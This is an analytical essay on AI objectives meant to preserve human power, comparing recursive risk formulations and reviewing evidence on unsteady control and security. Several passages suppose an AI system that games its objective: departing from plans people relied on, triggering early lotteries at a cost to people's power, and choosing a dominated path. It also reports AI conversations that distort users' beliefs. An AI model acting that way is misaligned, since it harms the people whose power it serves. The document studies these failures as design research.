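The gamble's value depends on when it is evaluated, even though the options stay the same. It is as good as a sure 0.87 bits at the second moment when evaluated from the first moment, but only 0.68 bits when evaluated from the second. The evaluation from the first moment includes that moment's lack of power in every total, which makes the good and bad outcomes proportionally more similar, so the risk counts for less. With ρ = 1, the gamble would be worth 1.00 bits from either moment.

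The system's behaviour then depends on when it can act, because Heitzig and Potham's rule ranks actions by the L of the states that follow. If the system chooses just before the second moment, it leans towards the sure option. If it can decide before the first moment, it leans towards the gamble, and it would have a reason to bind itself so that it can't switch later. Otherwise it would depart from a plan that people had relied on.

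One remedy is to record all past lack of power and always evaluate from the beginning. The ranking then stays the same throughout, but the record gradually cancels the extra caution. After ten moments at 0 bits, the gamble above is worth 0.98 bits, almost the figure for ρ = 1. The more people had lacked power in the past, the more risks such a system would take with their future power, which is hard to defend in an objective meant to protect the weak.

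### Risk first, then time

The reversal comes from the order of the steps. Heitzig and Potham's formula first combines the moments along each course of events, then combines the courses. The economists Kihlstrom and Mirman proposed this order in 1974. Selden and, separately, Epstein and Zin deal with risk first and then with time. *Comparative Risk Aversion* (Bommier, Chassagnon and Le Grand, 2010) compares the two orders.

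An Epstein-Zin version of the power objective in bits has two lines:

M = −(1/(ηρ))·log₂ E[2^(−ηρ·Vₙₑₓₜ)]

V = −(1/η)·log₂ ((1−γ)·2^(−ηP) + γ·2^(−ηM))

Here P is present power, Vₙₑₓₜ is the uncertain value of the next state, and M is the certain level that is as good as Vₙₑₓₜ. V is a steady equivalent in bits. As before, η is the aversion to fluctuation and ηρ is the aversion to risk. When ρ = 1, the formula ranks all options the same way as Heitzig and Potham's.

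This version is recursive for every positive η and ρ, since V depends only on present power and the values of the next states. In the example above, the gamble is worth 0.68 bits at both moments, so the sure option ranks higher each time. The formula also preserves delay invariance, because if every level of power falls by the same number of bits, V falls by that number and no ranking changes. But it violates the axiom that only the probabilities of the different values of T matter, because V also depends on when uncertainty resolves.

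Bommier and his co-authors also object to the Epstein-Zin order because they argue that a more risk-averse person should be more averse to any increase in risk, not just to choosing a gamble over a sure outcome. Making the good outcome of a coin toss better and the bad outcome worse clearly increases risk. The order of Kihlstrom and Mirman passes this test, but Epstein-Zin preferences can fail it. For example, people save more when their future income is uncertain, and we would expect this extra saving to grow with risk aversion. It does in the order of Kihlstrom and Mirman, but not always with Epstein-Zin preferences. A designer who raises the risk parameter in an Epstein-Zin objective can therefore rely on the system to favor sure outcomes over gambles more strongly, but not always to choose the safer of two gambles.

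### News that arrives early

Suppose a person has 2 bits of power at each of two moments, and a coin toss decides whether they have 1 bit or 3 bits at the third. With η = 1, ρ = 2 and equal weights, the Epstein-Zin version assigns these steady equivalents:

| Time of the toss | Epstein-Zin order | Heitzig and Potham's order |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the third moment | 1.80 | 1.85 |
| Just before the second moment | 1.83 | 1.85 |
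| Before the first moment | 1.85 | 1.85 |

The toss affects the same moment in the same way no matter when its result is known, yet the Epstein-Zin version gives a higher value the sooner the result is known. As with consumption, this happens when the objective is more averse to risk than to fluctuation, which here means a ρ greater than 1. If ρ is less than 1, the value is higher the later the result is known.

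Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki measured how strong the preference can be in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* (2014). They asked what share of their consumption, now and at all later times, a person would give up to have all risk resolved next month, and called this share the timing premium. The risk is in consumption, not income, so the person can't use the news to plan. With an elasticity of 1.5, the timing premium was 23% for a risk aversion of 7.5 and 29% for a risk aversion of 10. These values of elasticity and risk aversion are common in research on financial markets. The premium fell to about 7% to 10% when good and bad growth didn't persist. In a model with rare economic disasters, it rose from about 20% to about 40% when the disasters were persistent.

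They doubt that anyone would pay so much for news they can't use. They also reject anxiety as the explanation. If people dislike waiting, they should become more willing to bear a risk as the wait gets shorter, but a consistent recursive objective rules out such changes of mind. They knew of no market or experimental evidence on how strongly people prefer early news. Field studies have found that many people decline to learn useful medical test results.

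If one treats options like consumption, giving up 25% to 30% of them at every moment loses 0.42 to 0.51 bits. These figures depend on high risk aversion and an elasticity above 1. Heitzig and Potham require a positive η, which rules out such an elasticity, so the effect on power could be much smaller. In the example with three moments, having the toss before the second moment instead of the third is worth about 0.04 bits.

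Heitzig and Potham's measure of power already includes the benefit of early knowledge to people who make plans. Kreps and Porteus suggested that a preference for early news about consumption could reflect planning that the model leaves out, but this measure doesn't leave planning out. Suppose eight goals lie across a river. Either the bridge or the ferry will be running, with equal chances, and a person has time to go to only one of them. If they know which one is running before they set out, they can attain each goal for sure and have 3 bits of power. If they don't know, each goal has a capability of ½. With ζ = 2, the sum is 8 × ¼ = 2, so they have 1 bit. Knowing in advance adds 2 bits of power even if the objective has no preference for early news.

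A further bonus in the objective would reward early resolution of uncertainty even when nobody can use the information. A system could then raise its score by having a lottery drawn sooner, and would give up a little of people's power to do so. The preference for early resolution is therefore a fault of the Epstein-Zin version when it is applied to power, although a small one when ρ is close to 1.

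### Options that are worse however the coin lands

*On Monotone Recursive Preferences* (Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand, 2017) examines which recursive preferences are monotone. Roughly, a monotone preference never ranks an option below one that is worse however the uncertainty turns out. The paper finds that several Epstein-Zin models aren't monotone.

The version in bits can violate it too. In the following example, η = 1, ρ = 2, and there are two moments of equal weight. The coin toss happens between the two moments in both options:

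| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Power at the first moment | 1 | 1.95 |
| Power at the second moment, heads | 3 | 1.4 |
| Power at the second moment, tails | 1 | 0.4 |
| Steady equivalent if heads | 1.68 | 1.65 |
| Steady equivalent if tails | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Value in the Epstein-Zin version | 1.21 | 1.22 |

Option A gives a better path whether the coin lands heads or tails, yet the Epstein-Zin version ranks option B higher. That version evaluates the risk at the second moment on its own, before taking account of the first. The outcomes 1.4 and 0.4 differ less than 3 and 1 do, relative to the lack of power they leave, so option B gets a smaller risk penalty. Heitzig and Potham's order can't produce this result, because it compares complete courses of events.

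The difference here is only 0.01 bits, and choosing option B also loses little power. Still, an AI system that makes such choices would be hard to justify to the person affected, who could point out that it had chosen the worse path for them in either case.

One type of recursive preference that Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand do find to be monotone is called risk-sensitive. In terms of the lack of power, it has the form

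D(now) = 2^(−ηP₀) + γ·b·ln E[e^(D(next)/b)]

where a smaller b means more caution about risk. The cost is delay invariance. With η = 1 and b = 0.25, an even gamble on 1 or 3 bits at a final moment is worth a sure 1.41 bits. If both outcomes are one bit lower, the gamble is worth only 0.25 bits, so its value falls by more than one bit. A sure 1.35 bits ranks below the original gamble, but a sure 0.35 bits ranks above the lower one.

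That could even be desirable. The system would be more careful when people have little power and less careful when they have thousands of options, a distinction that the curved scale for fluctuation doesn't allow. But the designer would have to choose b for a particular range of power, and the choice would now depend on how long people take to reach their goals.

| Form of the objective | Separates risk from fluctuation | Recursive | Ignores the timing of news | Monotone | Delay-invariant |
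|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heitzig and Potham, ρ = 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heitzig and Potham, other ρ | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Epstein-Zin in bits, ρ other than 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Risk-sensitive | Yes | Yes | No, if it discounts the future | Yes | No |

### Losses that pass and losses that last

A disadvantage of ρ = 1 is that designers can't adjust the two aversions separately. With this setting, the objective also doesn't depend on whether bad luck persists.

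Suppose one coin decides whether a person has 3 bits and then 1 bit, or 1 bit and then 3 bits. Another coin decides whether they have 3 bits at both moments or 1 bit at both. With either coin, the person has an even chance of 1 or 3 bits at each moment. The only difference is that with the first coin a low moment always comes with a high one, while with the second a low level lasts. A third possibility is a fresh toss at each moment. With η = 1 and no discounting, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives these steady equivalents:

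| ρ | 3, 1 or 1, 3 | Fresh toss each time | 3, 3 or 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.68 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| 1 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.56 | 1.46 |

With ρ = 1, the three arrangements tie, as they would in the standard economic model, because a loss that lasts twice as long counts exactly twice as much. The coin that guarantees a recovery scores highest with ρ = 2, and the arrangement that stakes both moments on one toss scores highest with ρ = 0.5.

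From the last two columns we can calculate what Stanca calls the persistence premium, the share of consumption a person would give up at all times to remove persistence from their risks. With ρ = 2, replacing the lasting toss with fresh tosses is worth 0.10 bits at each moment, or about 7% of the person's options. Over a long series of moments, good and bad tosses nearly balance out, and the premium approaches 0.22 bits, or about 14%.

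The Epstein-Zin order gives a smaller premium. Persistence makes it harder for good and bad luck to even out, but as Stanca explains, it also makes the first outcome reveal more about later ones, which people who prefer early news value. For the two-moment example with η = 1 and ρ = 2, fresh tosses have a steady equivalent of 1.51 bits in the Epstein-Zin version, while the lasting toss stays at 1.46. The preference for early news removes about half of the premium. Stanca proves that for a broad class of preferences, including the Epstein-Zin model, the dislike of persistence outweighs the value of news, so the premium doesn't become negative.

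In Heitzig and Potham's order, a large ρ matters mainly for risks that last. Suppose a person has a steady 2 bits for 99 moments and an even gamble on 1 or 3 bits at one other moment. With η = 1, the gamble is worth a sure 1.67 bits at that moment if ρ = 2, and 1.68 bits if ρ = 1. If a single coin decides all hundred moments, the gamble is worth a sure 1.46 bits at each moment with ρ = 2. The lack of power at the other moments dilutes a brief risk, just as the first moment did in the reversal.

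The same arithmetic applies to people. If a hundred people each have 2 bits and one of them faces a lifelong gamble on 1 or 3 bits, that gamble is also worth 1.67 bits. If one coin decides for all of them, the gamble is worth 1.46 bits. Heitzig and Potham call ρ the uncertainty aversion parameter, but in a large population with a long future it has little effect on how the objective values most risks individuals face. It mainly matters for risks of lasting, widely shared loss.

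An objective against disempowerment has most reason to prevent such losses. A society can recover more easily from a year in which half of its members are weak than from an arrangement that leaves everyone weak permanently. The strongest case for a ρ above 1 is therefore that it protects against permanent and general disempowerment. Designers give up this protection when they set ρ = 1 to make the objective computable. The Epstein-Zin version keeps part of the protection and remains recursive.

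### What experiments show about lasting risks

Several experiments have tested whether people dislike persistence when they choose for themselves. Andersen, Harrison and their colleagues offered participants lotteries over incomes at different dates and found that participants were averse to correlation between those incomes. The usual model, which adds up utility across periods, did not represent their preferences properly. An objective with ρ = 1 has the same additive form.

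Lanier, Miao and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result without assuming a particular formula. They let people choose among payments that depended on both the date and the state of the world, then checked whether the choices were consistent with indifference to correlation between payments on different dates. Many choices were not, and the study found strong evidence that people were averse to correlation. The researchers conclude that credible models must allow people to prefer negative correlation.

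Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, measured attitudes to positive and negative correlation separately. For positive correlation, they took the sure immediate amount that a person finds as good as a lottery and calculated how much lower it is when the payments are perfectly correlated than when they are independent. On average, participants disliked positive correlation and liked negative correlation, but individuals differed, and the published version (2024) reports that many were insensitive to correlation altogether.

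For most participants, the two attitudes also differed in strength, which no value of ρ can reproduce. With ρ = 2, for instance, the expected squares behind the table above are 0.39 for the coin that guarantees a recovery, 0.46 for fresh tosses and 0.53 for the lasting toss. Fresh tosses always fall halfway between the other two, because they produce each of the four possible paths equally often. In Heitzig and Potham's order, the gain from negative correlation must therefore equal the loss from positive correlation. Most participants' choices don't follow this rule, but that alone doesn't make it a bad rule for an AI system.

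Stanca used the average result from Rohde and Yu's experiment to check the values that economists assume in models of financial markets. In one of these models, a small part of economic growth persists from month to month. An investor with a risk aversion of 7.5 would give up 30% of their consumption to remove that persistence, and one with a risk aversion of 10 would give up 40%. But a risk aversion of about 1.2 is enough to match the experiment if the elasticity is 1.5, and about 1 is enough if the elasticity is 1. So the experiments support a ρ above 1 for the average person, but they give no reason to make it large.

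These participants chose between payments of money, and a person who receives a large payment first can reduce the effect of persistence by saving some of it for the date of a small one. Someone who has lost their mobility or civil rights can't draw on an earlier surplus in this way, so the experiments may understate how much people would object to a lasting loss of power.

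## What does unsteady control cost a person who plans?

A short loss of control can do lasting damage if it interrupts something that takes time. A student who can't pay the fees for one term may lose their place at university, and if a builder loses a permit before the roof is on, the weather may ruin the house. People need control that lasts, or gaps in it that they can foresee, to complete their plans. Steadiness is therefore useful as a means, whatever value security may have in itself.

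### Plans need something to rest on

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman explains why people make plans instead of deciding everything in the moment. They have little time to think, and they need to coordinate what they do now with what they and others will do later. Plans are usually partial, as when someone decides in January to move abroad in the autumn and works out the details over the summer. Such a plan helps only if the person treats the decision as settled and it is consistent with their beliefs about the world. They can't sensibly plan to do something in October if they expect to be unable to do it.

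Someone who may lose control of their time or money at any moment has fewer plans open to them, even if they have as much control on average as anyone else. An interruption in one month can also disrupt later months, because later steps in a plan depend on earlier ones.

Joseph Raz applied a similar idea to law in *The Rule of Law and Its Virtue* (1977). He argued that law can guide people's behaviour only if it is public, clear, relatively stable and not retroactive. People need to know the law for long-term planning as well as for everyday decisions. For example, a business plan that pays off only after several years depends on tax and company law. Raz's standard allows laws to change, as long as people can find out in time and changes are not too frequent. Raz accepted that an oppressive regime could meet this standard while leaving people little freedom, so having predictable control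 is a separate advantage from having a lot of it.

### A project that takes three months

Suppose a project needs three months of control in a row, and a person has control in six months out of twelve. Whether they can finish depends on how the six months are arranged. In the table, 1 stands for a month with control and 0 for a month without.

| Arrangement | Changes | Longest spell in months | Projects finished |
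|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

All five arrangements have the same average and the same spread, so a penalty on the spread of control treats them alike. A penalty on each change, of the kind Gilboa studied, does better because it ranks the single block above alternate months. But it can't distinguish the second arrangement from the third, because both have five changes, even though the person finishes a project only in the third.

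If a fair coin decides each month whether the person has control, they have about a 58% chance of finishing at least one project. Of the 4,096 equally likely sequences of twelve tosses, 2,391 contain a run of three or more months with control. The coin gives the person an average of six months of control. If a lottery instead assigned exactly six months at random, the chance would be 61%.

Random interruptions do far more harm to longer projects. If a fair coin decides each month whether a person has control, the average wait to complete k consecutive months of control is 2^(k+1) − 2 months. That is 14 months for a three-month project, ten and a half years for a six-month project and about 680 years for a one-year project. A spell of control that has just begun has a 1 in 2,048 chance of lasting a year. If control instead continues from each month to the next with a probability of 90%, the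 chance is 31%. The person can still have control half of the time, provided that periods without control are equally persistent.

Some activities don't suffer in this way. If unfinished work survives an interruption, as a half-written book does, someone who has control in alternate months can still finish a three-month project in the fifth month. Someone whose tasks each take less than a month can complete six under any of the arrangements. The cost of unsteady control depends on how long projects take and how well they survive a pause. If two people take turns holding an office, this is a reason to make each term at least as long as the projects the office exists to carry out.

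### What advance notice adds

Now suppose the person can afford to start the project only once, perhaps because the materials are expensive. Each month's outcome still depends on a coin flip, but the person may learn the results early.

| What the person knows at the start of a month | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| Whether they have control this month | 25% |
| This month and the next | 44% |
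| This month and the next two | 58% |

Without notice, the best they can do is start in a month when they have control and hope that the next two tosses also give them control. With one month's notice, they can wait until they see two months of control in a row, and then need only one more. With two months' notice, they can wait until success is certain, so further notice adds nothing. Notice is therefore useful up to about the length of the project that remains after the first month. No amount of notice helps someone who has control in alternate months, because they never have it for three months in a row.

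Advance notice improves the person's prospects even when their control in every month stays the same. A penalty calculated only from the path of that control, whether from its spread or its jumps, can't reflect the improvement.

### Where the measure of power already counts the cost

Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power includes much of this cost, because a future loss of control lowers a person's measured power today for any goal that takes time.

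To see how much, suppose that a person has eight possible goals. Four need one month of control and four need three months in a row, all within the coming year. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, a person at the start of the year has the following power:

| Control during the year | Chance of attaining a long goal | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One block of six months | 100% | 3 |
| Coin each month, any number of starts | 58% | 2.42 |
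| Coin each month, one start, two months' notice | 58% | 2.42 |
| Coin each month, one start, no notice | 25% | 2.09 |
| Alternate months | 0% | 2 |

The person with alternate months has one bit less power than the person with a single block, even before any penalty on fluctuation. Two months' notice adds a third of a bit to the power of someone who can start only once. The risk of losing control also reduces power, even if the loss never comes. If someone has control now but has a 10% chance each month of losing it for good, their capability for each long goal is 0.81 and their power is 2.73 bits instead of 3.

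Raising η, the aversion to fluctuation, to protect long projects would have almost no effect when a person has control in alternate months. The person's measured power stays close to 2 bits until near the end of the year, in months with and without control, because the short goals are never more than a month away. Unsteady control ruins long projects, but this lowers the person's measured power without making it fluctuate much, and η penalizes only fluctuation.

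For slower changes, the higher η can count the same loss twice. Suppose the person knows that they will have control for six months and then lose it permanently. During the first four months they can still begin any project, so they have 3 bits of power. In the fifth and sixth months it is too late to begin a long one, so they have 2 bits, although they still have full control. Their average over the six months is 2.67 bits, which already reflects the lost projects. With η = 1, the steady equivalent is 2.58 bits. If the designer's only reason for subtracting the further 0.08 bits is that people can't finish long projects, the objective counts the loss of those projects twice.

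The same penalty isn't double counting if the designer has a different reason for it, such as the view that a bit of power matters more to someone who has few options. It also isn't double counting if the measure leaves out the loss, which can happen when the ruined project isn't among the possible goals or when the model of human behaviour wrongly predicts that the person would finish it.

The measure can include what a person loses when the AI system gives no advance notice of its actions. Heitzig and Potham prove that if their system can bind itself in advance, it does at least as well, and usually better, by committing to what it would have done anyway, because a person who knows how the system will act can plan around it. The incentive to commit doesn't depend on η. The proof covers one perfectly rational person and a system that always takes the best action. Heitzig and Potham also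 point out that a system generally couldn't communicate every detail of a complicated policy, so it would have to choose which commitments to make known, much as legislators rely on general rules.

### Costs that the measure can miss

One gap arises because a goal counts as attained as soon as the person is in one of its states. Anyone who has a home this month therefore has a capability of 1 for the goal "having a home". A person who has a home only in alternate months has a capability of 1 in one month and, with a discount factor of 0.99, 0.99 in the next. The goal adds almost as much to their power as it does for someone who never has to move. Raising η doesn't help, since measured power hardly changes when the person loses or regains a home.

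A better remedy is to include goals that take duration into account, such as having lived in the same place for five years. The world model's states must then record how long things have lasted. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham describe a version in which each possible goal is a finite continuation of the course of events, so staying in one home for sixty months would be a goal of its own. They propose it for a different reason, which is that a handwritten list of goals may include many more variants of some kinds of goals than of others.

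Another gap is in the model of how people behave. Interruptions may leave people tired, anxious or reluctant to start anything, and a model that leaves this out overestimates what they can attain. Heitzig and Potham suggest a model that mixes habit with deliberate but error-prone choice, where the precision of people's choices may vary with their situation. For a person with eight options, for example, lowering precision from 3 to 2 reduces power from about 2.1 bits to about 1.1. If unstable conditions reduce precision and the model includes this, the system already has a reason to prevent those conditions.

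Distress may also matter when it doesn't affect anyone's choices. A measure of power omits such distress unless people's possible goals include being free of it. An additional penalty on fluctuation could serve as a proxy for the omitted distress, but only a crude one, because it depends only on how much measured power fluctuates.

### Workers who don't control their hours

Many retail and restaurant workers lose and regain control of their time from week to week, so their experience offers evidence about the size of these costs. Schneider and Harknett (2019), in *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing*, surveyed 27,792 hourly workers at 80 large American retail and food-service companies. About two-thirds received their schedules less than two weeks in advance, and one-third less than a week in advance. On average, weekly hours differed by 32% between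 the longest and shortest weeks of the past month.

Workers with unstable schedules were worse off on all three of the survey's measures of wellbeing. The next table compares people who had a shift cancelled in the past month with people who did not, after adjusting for wages, household income, average hours and other characteristics:

| | Shift cancelled | No shift cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological distress | 64% | 43% |
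| Poor sleep | 82% | 72% |
| Unhappiness | 43% | 26% |

Both short notice and variation in weekly hours were associated with distress. The result for hours suggests that variation may do harm apart from being unpredictable, although people whose hours vary may also find them harder to predict. In the 2018 working paper behind this study, conflict between work and the rest of life accounted for a much larger part of the associations than economic insecurity did, as one would expect if unstable schedules harm people mainly by upsetting their other plans. The same paper cites an experiment by Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais in which workers would accept 20% lower wages for a job with a week's notice of schedules.

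The survey can't establish that schedules caused the distress. Workers were recruited through Facebook advertisements and questioned only once, and employers who cancel shifts may be worse in other ways. The survey also doesn't separate the harm of losing power from the additional harm of fluctuation. A worker who has to cancel a child's medical appointment has failed to achieve a goal, which a forward-looking measure of power would already count. Poor sleep is more likely to be a harm that the measure misses.

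A randomized trial at the clothing retailer Gap provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. It covered 28 stores in San Francisco and Chicago, 19 of which introduced more stable schedules. Managers in those 19 stores gave workers more regular shifts, promised some part-time staff at least 20 hours a week, added staff at busy times and let workers swap shifts through an app. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* reports that productivity rose by 5.1% and sales by 3.3%.

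The effects on workers were smaller and less certain. Williams, Lambert and colleagues found in *Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report* (2019) that sleep quality improved by 6% to 8%, or about 0.2 points on a four-point scale. They found no clear effect on conflict between work and family, and mixed evidence on stress and money problems. Stress fell by 15% among parents and by 9% among people with a second job, and both groups have other commitments to plan around. These subgroup results fit the idea that steadiness helps planning, but only 697 of 1,447 eligible workers answered the survey.

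The trial provides little evidence about the effect of advance notice itself, because Gap had already given all its stores, including the comparison stores, two weeks' notice and abolished on-call shifts before it began. The changes it tested also gave workers more control, not just steadier control, since the app let them choose shifts and some got more hours. Schedules became only modestly more stable, partly because head office continued to change shipments, promotions and managers' visits at short notice. Williams and colleagues report that customer demand explained only 30% of the variation in staffing hours, so the company could have reduced much of the instability.

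### Stress and the sense of control

Laboratory experiments can separate predictability from control. Earlier experiments had found that rats showed weaker stress responses when they could predict or control the timing of electric shocks. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, De Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) studied how people's stress changes with their uncertainty as they learn. In each of 320 rounds, 45 participants saw a picture of one of two rocks and guessed whether a snake was under it. Whenever there was a snake, they received a painful shock to the hand. The chance of a snake under each rock changed every 26 to 38 rounds, so participants had to keep learning.

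The researchers used each person's guesses to estimate how likely that person thought a shock was. If the estimate is p, the remaining uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and zero when the person is sure. Participants reported the most stress when this uncertainty was highest, even after controlling for how many shocks they had just received. Their pupils and skin conductance responded in the same way, although only 22 people had usable pupil recordings and 37 had usable skin recordings.

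Strictly alternating shock and no shock gives the same spread as deciding each shock with a fair coin, but leaves no uncertainty once a person knows the pattern. The findings therefore suggest that people should find alternation less stressful than the coin. But the findings aren't direct evidence about power, because participants could not prevent the shocks, only predict them. Participants whose stress followed uncertainty more closely also made better predictions, with a correlation of 0.37 for reported stress, so stress wasn't purely harmful.

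A few studies have followed people's sense of control over longer periods. Eizenman, Nesselroade and colleagues (1997) asked older people every week for several months how much control they felt they had over their lives. Those whose answers varied more from week to week were more likely to die within five years. This study comes closer than the others to measuring fluctuation in one person's control, but declining health could have caused both the unsteady answers and the deaths. People's sense of control can also change when their actual options don't.

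Much larger studies have examined slow trends instead of weekly swings. Infurna, Ram and Gerstorf, in *Level and change in perceived control predict 19-year mortality*, found that among 2,840 American adults, both the average level of perceived control and its rate of change over 16 years predicted deaths. This is evidence that a steady decline in perceived control is dangerous, but it doesn't show that rapid swings are dangerous too.

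### Following people who use AI

Researchers would have to observe the same people repeatedly to find out how AI systems affect the steadiness of people's power. The largest study of disempowerment in AI use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), could not do this because privacy restrictions limited it to one conversation at a time. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that a conversation might distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgments or lead to actions that conflict with the user's values. Among severe cases, the potential to distort beliefs was the most common, occurring in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

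This concept differs from power as the capability to attain many goals. Sharma and colleagues note that a prisoner with few options can still see their situation clearly and act on their own values. Their results still matter for planning, because someone with false beliefs about their situation will make plans that fail.

A rate per conversation doesn't measure how the harm is distributed over people and time. Suppose everyone has a thousand conversations a year and one in a thousand is severe. If severe conversations occur at random, about 63% of users have at least one, and most of those have only one or two. If they all involve the same people, one user in a thousand has a severe conversation every time. Sharma and colleagues argue that the harm compounds with repetition, because people who act on distorted beliefs end up in circumstances that reflect those beliefs. A study would have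 to follow individual users over time to test this.

Sharma and colleagues found that between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common in conversations on which users had given feedback. But they compared different conversations from different times, and the kinds of users who give feedback may have changed.

In a 2025 randomized trial, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks and measured their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Four weeks is too short to show whether users complete projects that take months, and none of these outcomes measures what a person is able to do. To study power, researchers would need to ask the same people at regular intervals which goals they could achieve, how far ahead they could count on being able to achieve them, and which plans they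 had given up.

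## Does steady power have value of its own?

Suppose a measure of power already counted every plan ruined by an interruption and all sleep lost to worry. Two people could then have the same total power over their lifetimes, one steadily and the other with ups and downs, with no further difference in what they achieve or how they feel. If steadiness has value of its own, the steady person is still better off, or the steady arrangement is still fairer.

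Philosophers have rarely asked whether steady power has value of its own, but they have argued at length about why people need security and whether the good times in a life make up for the bad ones.

### Security of expectation

In *Principles of the Civil Code*, Jeremy Bentham calls security the principal object of the law. He argues that people, unlike animals, feel pleasure and pain in advance, and that their expectations let them plan and connect the moments of a life into a whole. Someone who loses what they expected to keep therefore suffers both the loss and what Bentham calls the pain of disappointed expectation. He considers never having had the thing a lesser evil, and a merely negative one.

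Bentham's discussion of taxes suggests that a person's power can fluctuate without threatening their security, if they expect the changes. A government has to take some property to protect the rest. Bentham distinguishes a regular deduction that people expect from an attack on security, which is an "unforeseen shock" that alarms everyone. Taking the same sum can have either effect, depending on how the government collects it. By this reasoning, a person whose power falls every winter on a schedule they have known for years loses power but not security.

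People can also be disappointed while their conditions stay steady. If a prisoner expects to go home on Monday and the authorities cancel his release, his daily life stays the same, yet he suffers the harm that Bentham describes. Heitzig and Potham's measure would record the cancellation as a fall in power, because the measure counts goals that a person can attain later.

### Holding on to what one has

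The economist Amartya Sen judges people's lives by their freedom to achieve "functionings", such as being well nourished. Wolff and de-Shalit (2007), who build on his work in *Disadvantage*, argue that this leaves out the freedom to sustain functionings. One of their examples, taken from Sen, is the Sundarban forest in Bangladesh and India, where poor people collect wild honey among protected tigers. A collector may earn enough to eat today but risks their life to do so.

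Wolff and de-Shalit later summarized their idea of secure functionings by saying that people need to be able to maintain a certain level over time and to be free from the worry of losing it. Neither requirement counts against a rise in power, or against a fall that leaves a person safely above that level.

Is such security good in itself, or only because it makes losses less likely? Herington (2019), in *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being*, imagines three women whose lives look the same from the outside between the age of 30 and their deaths in car accidents at 40. Ava learns at 30 that she has a heart defect with a 30% chance of killing her in any given year. Bao has the same defect, but a laboratory mix-up leaves everyone believing she is healthy. Carol is healthy and knows it. Ava and Bao each had about a 3% chance of surviving the defect for ten years, yet it never harmed their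 health.

Ava knew of the danger and presumably lived in fear, so her life was worse. Herington argues that Bao's life was as good as Carol's. One objection is that Bao wanted to be free of risk but wasn't. Herington replies that whether such a wish comes true makes little difference to people who never find out, and that an adviser who knew how Bao's life would go would have no reason to wish the danger away. Another objection is that nobody can make reasonable plans while their vital needs are at risk. Herington answers that planning requires the belief that one is secure, which Bao had. He concludes that only feeling secure and believing that one is secure contribute directly to well-being.

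This is a judgment in hindsight. Beforehand, anyone would choose Carol's prospects over Bao's, and a system that acts on people's behalf always has to decide beforehand. But the system doesn't need a penalty on fluctuation to prefer Carol's prospects. A risk of loss already lowers a person's power on Heitzig and Potham's measure, so Bao's power is lower than Carol's all along, and just as steady.

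### Control that someone else can withdraw

Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, compares three accounts of what makes a choice free. For Thomas Hobbes, a choice is free as long as nothing prevents a person from doing what they want, which implies that prisoners can free themselves by learning to like prison. To avoid this implication, Isaiah Berlin required every option to be open, like a row of open doors, including those the person doesn't want to use. Pettit objects that open doors are not enough if a doorkeeper can shut them at will. Even if the doorkeeper never does, the person gets through only because someone else allows it. Pettit calls this domination and argues that it makes a choice unfree however kind the doorkeeper is.

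Pettit's objection applies even while a person's power lasts. Suppose a landlord can evict a tenant whenever he likes but is so fond of her that he never will. Her power is high and steady, but on Pettit's view she is still unfree.

*Freedom and Actual Interference* quotes a reply by the philosopher Ian Carter, who holds that dominated people are less free because they are more likely to suffer interference. If Carter is right, a measure based on probabilities already counts the harm. If Pettit is right, the tenant is unfree even when the chance of eviction is zero. Her power is then already perfectly steady, so making it steadier would not help her, and she needs a legal right to stay.

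The next table shows which cases each argument counts as a failure of security or freedom, and which of them a penalty on fluctuation would count:

| Case | Bentham | Wolff and de-Shalit | Pettit | Penalty on fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sailor signs up for a long voyage that he wants to make | No | No | No | Yes |
| An official seizes a shop without warning or legal grounds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
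| An illness suddenly ends a career | Where the law could have prevented it | Yes | No | Yes |
| A landlord could evict a tenant at will but never does | If she fears eviction | If there is a real risk or worry | Yes | No |

All three arguments support protecting people from loss or dependence. None of them gives a reason to object to the sailor's voyage, a dip in power that he foresaw and chose.

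### Can a later gain make up for an earlier loss?

Steady power might also be valuable because it is fair between the times of a person's life. The traditional answer is that this fairness is unnecessary because the same person lives through all those times. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that a person should not prefer a smaller present good to a greater future one. On his view, it is prudent to accept a bad year for the sake of two good ones.

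John Rawls and Thomas Nagel accepted this reasoning within one life but objected to using it between lives. Utilitarians, who seek the greatest total welfare, allow one person's gain to outweigh another person's loss. Otsuka (2012), in *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, quotes Nagel's complaint that this treats many people's claims as if they belonged to a single life. A larger gain tomorrow compensates someone for a sacrifice today only if that same person receives it. Nagel therefore wanted equality to apply to people's prospects for their whole lives "from birth to death", as Wagland quotes him, and not to what they have at any one time.

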